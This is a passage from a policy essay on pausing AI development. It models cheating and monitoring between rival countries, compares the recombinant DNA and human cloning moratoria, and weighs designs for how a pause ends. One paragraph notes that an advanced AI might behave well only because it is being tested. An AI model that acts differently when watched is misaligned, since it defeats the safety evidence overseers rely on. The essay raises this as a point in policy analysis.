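The treaty's defenders want to restrict research early partly to avoid monitoring home computers later, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also argue that racing ahead is more likely to produce tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reply as long as the research ban works. If better algorithms leaked anyway, governments would have to choose between watching far more people and letting the pause fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that monitoring cannot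 last forever, so they want to use the pause to make people more intelligent.

The two fears could also come true together if careful countries kept a pause in force for decades while less careful ones built the technology.

### How long could rivals keep an agreement?

Chips that accumulate during a pause make cheating more tempting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the country that is behind cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it has been copying much of its progress from the leader, and there is less and less left to copy. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

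Let w be this number of months, and m the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect a cheat. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2, and an open race 1. Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and w falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

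| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equally advanced, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these months are not forecasts. But the model shows why an agreement could become harder to keep even when nobody has broken it. This matters for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. If the countries also agreed to stop adding computing power, the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink.

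In the model, even with just enough monitoring to leave cheaters worse off on average, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time.

### Gene splicing and cloning

A moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, ended quickly. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues called for a halt to experiments with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to experiments with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer (*Trust in Science*). Scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975, attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the research should resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976.

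The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research required stricter precautions for more dangerous work. The riskiest work required airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. It could also amend the rules, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

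In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) argues that Asilomar succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves, wanted to get back to work, and settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. He doubts the same approach would work for disputes over ethics, religion or economic interests.

Human cloning raised the same disputes. After the birth of a cloned sheep in Scotland, a US bioethics commission recommended in 1997 that Congress ban the cloning of children. The ban would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and an expert report would be due before the deadline. *Recommendations of the Commission* called the technique unsafe but left open whether the country should eventually allow it or ban it permanently. President Clinton's bill (1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) would have required a review in the fifth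 year.

Congress never passed such a law. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015), the two sides could not agree whether to ban cloning for research too. The US Food and Drug Administration said that anyone wanting to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions (The New Atlantis' *Part Four*). This resembles Barnett's third route, in which an activity is legal in theory but regulators do not allow it.

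Russia's temporary ban on human cloning lapsed for almost three years, then returned without an end date. The country adopted the ban in 2002 and let it expire in June 2007, according to The Moscow Times' *Human Cloning Ban Extended*. JURIST's *Russia president signs bill extending human cloning ban* (2010) reports that Russia restored it in March 2010, to last until the state decided how to regulate cloning. More than 50 other countries have outlawed attempts to clone people, although negotiations on a global treaty broke down (Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*).

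American bioethicists also gave Barnett's supporters some reason to be suspicious of temporary measures. In 2002 ten members of a presidential council backed a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, while seven preferred regulation (PBS (2002)). Seven of the moratorium's ten supporters thought the government should eventually ban this research, according to Walen (2002), in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*.

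Demand and the nature of the objections probably explain much of the difference between gene splicing and human cloning. Thousands of biologists wanted to use gene splicing, and experiments could show whether it was dangerous. Few people wanted to clone a child, and many of the objections would have remained even if doctors had made cloning safe.

Companies and governments want AI far more than anyone wanted cloning, so a broad pause seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent. But an advanced AI, unlike bacteria, might behave well just because it is being tested, so evidence that AI is safe may take much longer to persuade people. Some people will object to superintelligence however safe it is.

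### What should happen if nobody acts?

A law that pauses AI has to specify whether the pause will lapse or continue if politicians do nothing. Supporters of the pause have to argue for keeping it if it would otherwise lapse, while developers have to argue for ending it if it would otherwise continue.

| Design | Who bears the burden of proof | Which fear it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| End date, with a vote needed to renew | Supporters of the pause | That it will never end |
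| Published safety test | Developers | That it will end too early |
| Independent body that decides | Developers, if work needs approval; supporters, if the pause needs renewal | Both, if the body is competent and independent |

An end date forces politicians to reconsider a law, but they may let a good one expire through neglect, as Russia did. In 1997 the campaign group now called ETC Group complained that "A five year ban is no ban at all" and that the ban would run out around the time commercial cloning became possible. AI companies could likewise spend a pause preparing for the day it ended.

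A fixed end date gives rival countries less reason to cheat as it approaches. If a country needs six months to catch up and the pause ends in four, it gains little by cheating. In Gan's example with cheap monitoring, this point comes 31.8 months into the 36-month pause. The effect disappears if everyone expects the pause to be renewed at the last minute.

A published test prevents a pause from ending just because time has passed. Barnett's warning about proof applies most strongly to this design. A test that set an acceptable level of risk would avoid the problem if experts could measure that risk. Aguirre's "high assurance" is less strict than proof, but someone would have to decide how much assurance is enough.

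Developers also need a way to gather the evidence. The rules for recombinant DNA let scientists learn from safer experiments first. Manheim compares AI safety research during a pause to laboratory work on nuclear power, which can continue while bomb tests are illegal.

An independent body could respond to new evidence in either direction, and could revise tests that developers had learned to game. But it might be as reluctant to approve anything as Barnett thinks American nuclear regulators are, or it might give in to companies. The NIH had an interest in seeing good research resume, while the US drug regulator had already said it would refuse to approve cloning. It also matters what question the body has to answer. Germany's ethics commission found that the country could do without nuclear power, which is a separate question from whether the reactors were unsafe.

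Combining the designs would probably work better than relying on one. Lawmakers could publish a test, ask an independent body to report on whether anyone had passed it, and require a vote on the report by a fixed date. The 1997 commission's proposal for cloning was similar, though it had no published test. A combined law would still need a default for when the vote is tied or never happens. People who fear extinction more than delay will want the pause to continue in that case, and those who fear delay more will want it to lapse.

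### How forecasts change support

People who agree about the danger of AI may disagree about a pause because they expect it to last different lengths of time. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, building superintelligence now is worth 0.800 and an eight-year pause that ends on time is worth 0.862. The next table shows what the pause is worth if it fails in different ways, and how likely each failure would have to be before a person should oppose the pause. Each row assumes the only other possibility is a pause that ends on time.

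| What goes wrong | Value | Highest acceptable chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| It collapses after one year, with no other harm | 0.818 | Any |
| It collapses after one year, and a careless developer builds superintelligence with a 25% risk | 0.743 | 52% |
| It never ends, and a good outcome would have made the world twice as good | 0.500 | 17% |
| It never ends, and a good outcome would have made the world ten times as good | 0.100 | 8% |
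| It never ends, and a good outcome would have made the world only 10% better | 0.909 | Any |

Someone who expects superintelligence to make the world ten times better should oppose this pause if they see even a 10% chance it will never end. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% includes delays of 11 or 20 years, so it doesn't measure that chance. Someone who expects only a 10% improvement would rather have a permanent pause than one that ends on time.

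Expecting a pause to last longer can either reduce or increase support for it. Barnett was unsure about a brief pause and opposed an indefinite one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from a short pause and want one that lasts for decades. Good evidence that governments could enforce a pause for decades would therefore give Barnett a stronger reason to oppose it, and give Yudkowsky and Soares a stronger reason to support it.
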